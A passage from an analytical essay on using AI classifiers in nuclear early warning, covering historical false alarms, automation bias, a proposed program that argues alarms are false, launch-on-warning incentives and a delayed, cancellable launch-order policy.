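The false alarm of 1983 is the usual example of a person overruling a machine, but Petrov's own explanations suggest it could easily have gone otherwise. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) quotes Petrov, who mentioned the small number of missiles, "a funny feeling in my gut" and not wanting to be responsible for starting a third world war.

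Petrov doubted the alarm without any evidence that sunlight on clouds had caused it. His argument from the small number of missiles was sensible, but it would not have helped in November 1979, when a false alarm showed an all-out attack. The Oko system was also new, so he had no long run of correct reports to reassure him. After ten years without a false alarm, an officer in his position might have believed the warning. Horowitz worries about this case, in which a future officer leaves the judgement to the machine.

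Too little trust in a program can be just as harmful as too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A missile warning crew could likewise reject a program's correct classification of an alarming signal as harmless.

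Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He thinks a little too much doubt may be useful in detecting missile attacks, because it guards against automation bias. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this model. If the model is right, the most dangerous time would probably be soon after a classifier enters service with impressive test results, before crews have seen how it fails.

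Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best protection against misplaced trust in a machine's output comes from designs that make people check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For a warning crew, this favours a display that has operators enter their own verdict before they see the classifier's score. The extra step would take seconds, which theatre crews may not have.

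### A program that argues the alarm is false

Sankaran proposes using AI to strengthen people's doubts about alarms. He argues that the American warning system already processes data quickly and that more AI would improve its speed and quality only slightly. The physicist Richard Garwin has complained that the decision-maker's role in the system is "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Sankaran would add a program that looks for evidence that an alarm is false and presents the case for restraint, even when everyone involved is convinced that an attack is under way.

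Sankaran cites another case from 1983 to support his point that restraint has sometimes depended on luck. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, recommended not raising American readiness. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and said he had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried Soviet leaders were. Perroots was responding to intelligence about Soviet forces rather than a missile warning, but the case still supports Sankaran's point. A program could give officers reasons on which to base such decisions, so that they need not rely on instinct.

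The program could check whether the Sun, a cloud and the satellite were in line, whether anyone had announced a launch from that site, whether a test was running on the warning computers, and whether different command posts were displaying the same attack. These checks cover the main causes of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. An officer could verify each result in a minute or two without understanding the program.

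The value of a system that looks for innocent explanations would depend on how much more often it found them for false alarms than for real attacks. Suppose it finds a strong innocent explanation for 90 per cent of false alarms and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of real attacks. Finding one then divides the odds of an attack by 18. If it finds one just as often in real attacks, because it was designed always to argue for restraint, the explanation provides no information about whether an attack is under way. Leaders would learn to ignore the system, or they would believe it during an attack.

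Sankaran suggests training the program on earlier false alarms and failures, but there are far too few serious ones for that. Crews dismiss many routine false tracks every day, but these are mostly the easy cases. A checklist that engineers write by hand from the known causes would be more practical, with machine learning limited to parts of it, such as recognising glint. The checklist would also need data directly from the sensors, because a faulty display could give it false information too.

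### Whether governments would rely more on launch under attack

The last factor in the formula depends mainly on policy. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. Saalman notes that China's white paper a year later returned to a vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems". Such promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but humans can still decide to launch sooner and on weaker evidence than before.

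Better warning could encourage countries to launch on warning alone, an effect that accuracy figures do not measure. A country that cannot confirm an attack before the warheads arrive cannot launch under attack, so its chance of acting on warning alone is close to zero. Faster and more trusted warning makes the option possible. False alarms might then fall by 80 per cent while the chance of launching on warning alone rose from almost nothing.

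Analysts disagree about whether competition in AI leads states to adopt riskier nuclear postures or whether those postures lead states to use AI. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus*, published in 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that a state that fears falling behind in AI may use more of it in its nuclear forces and adopt a riskier posture, such as launching on warning. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* says that China has more reason to use AI to process early-warning data as it builds a system that would let it launch on warning. If the second account is right, China would probably have moved toward this posture even without AI, and a better classifier would make the posture somewhat safer.

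Leaders might even want some risk of a mistaken launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that a government can make a nuclear threat more believable by limiting its own freedom to back down, for example by adopting a launch-on-warning policy. The study tested how British members of parliament and two samples of the public responded to a more extreme version, automated launch. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against countries that helped to defend it. Results from all three groups gave some evidence, though not consistently, that people found the threat more credible or were readier to give in to it when an automated system backed it.

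The experiments did not test whether a government with fewer false alarms would make such threats more readily. This seems plausible, because the policy's main drawback is the danger of an accident, which a better classifier would appear to reduce. The public participants thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of parliament did not. If legislators elsewhere agree with the members of parliament, fear of accidents may not restrain governments much.

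Supporters of AI in warning, such as Messmer, reply that it would give leaders more time. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgements, and that a minute or two more might let them think carefully. The extra time would help most with false alarms that new evidence soon exposes, as happened within about six minutes in November 1979. It would help less if military planners used the time to offer the president more options, or if the president treated an early, confident report as a reason to decide early.

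How much time leaders have matters less if they don't need to act before the warheads land. Horowitz argues that the main influence on how a country uses AI will be its confidence in its second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. A confident government has little reason to take risks for speed, but one that fears losing its arsenal might accept an unreliable system if it offered a chance to launch in time. He names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to do this.

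The argument also applies to AI that helps find an opponent's missiles. According to a 2018 Tsinghua University report described by Saalman, better American tracking of mobile launchers worried China and Russia and could add to the pressure to strike first. Horowitz doubts that tracking would work so well, since launchers can move after a sensor finds them and before a weapon arrives. Even if he is right, American software could make Chinese leaders less sure that their missiles would survive. They could then become more willing to act on a warning, and that might outweigh any improvement in their own classifiers. Lin therefore recommends judging the risks of AI in the context of a country's whole nuclear posture.

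### A launch order that the president can cancel

The United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when officials feared that a Soviet strike could destroy its land-based Minuteman missiles. Falcone and colleagues argue that this reason has weakened. In simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian strike than before it, because it would have no reason to hit the silos Russia had just emptied.

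They favour a policy called decide under attack, which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed. It would work as follows:

1. The president receives a warning and orders some or all of the nuclear forces to carry out a delayed strike.
2. Officers look for proof, such as confirmation from more sensors or the explosion of the first warheads.
3. If the warning proves false, the president cancels the order.
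4. If the attack is real, the forces carry out the strike, even if the president has died or communications have failed.

The president would no longer have to choose between launching on uncertain evidence and perhaps losing the ability to respond. Falcone and colleagues suggest leaving the bombers on the ground at first, so the preparations look less threatening if the warning is false.

Suppose, as an invented example, that under the present policy a president who believed a false alarm would order a launch in 10 per cent of cases. With a delayed order, which feels safer, the president orders a launch in 50 per cent of cases, but cancellation fails only once in 100. The chance of a mistaken launch then falls 20-fold, from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A classifier that removes 80 per cent of false alarms reduces the risk fivefold, if nobody's behaviour changes. The delayed order does better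 as long as cancellation fails less than 4 per cent of the time.

Delaying the launch order also protects against false alarms that no classifier can prevent, whether they come from sunlight, a faulty chip or simulated data, and it still works if everybody believes the alarm. If a government adopted both measures, the risk with these figures would fall 100-fold, from one mistaken launch in 10,000 years to one in a million years.

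After a false alarm, however, a delayed order avoids a mistaken launch only if the cancellation reaches every crew that received the order, including those on submarines, which are hard to contact quickly. Under a launch-under-attack policy, by contrast, no missiles are launched unless the president acts. Falcone and colleagues answer that after a false alarm there would be no damage from warheads, so other means of communication should still work. That is probably true of most false alarms. The dangerous exception would be a fault that both caused the alarm and cut the links to the forces, so engineers would need to look for equipment shared by the warning system and those links.

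The president could avoid this danger by giving no order and waiting for proof, but would then have to rely on successors and communications surviving a real attack. A middle option is an order that takes effect only after a long delay and can be cancelled in several ways.

Both forms of waiting suit a country whose weapons would mostly survive an attack, but they are much harder for one that expects to lose most of its arsenal in the first half hour. Its leaders would probably refuse to wait. A better classifier might then be the only one of these safeguards available to them, and they might be tempted to rely on it too much.
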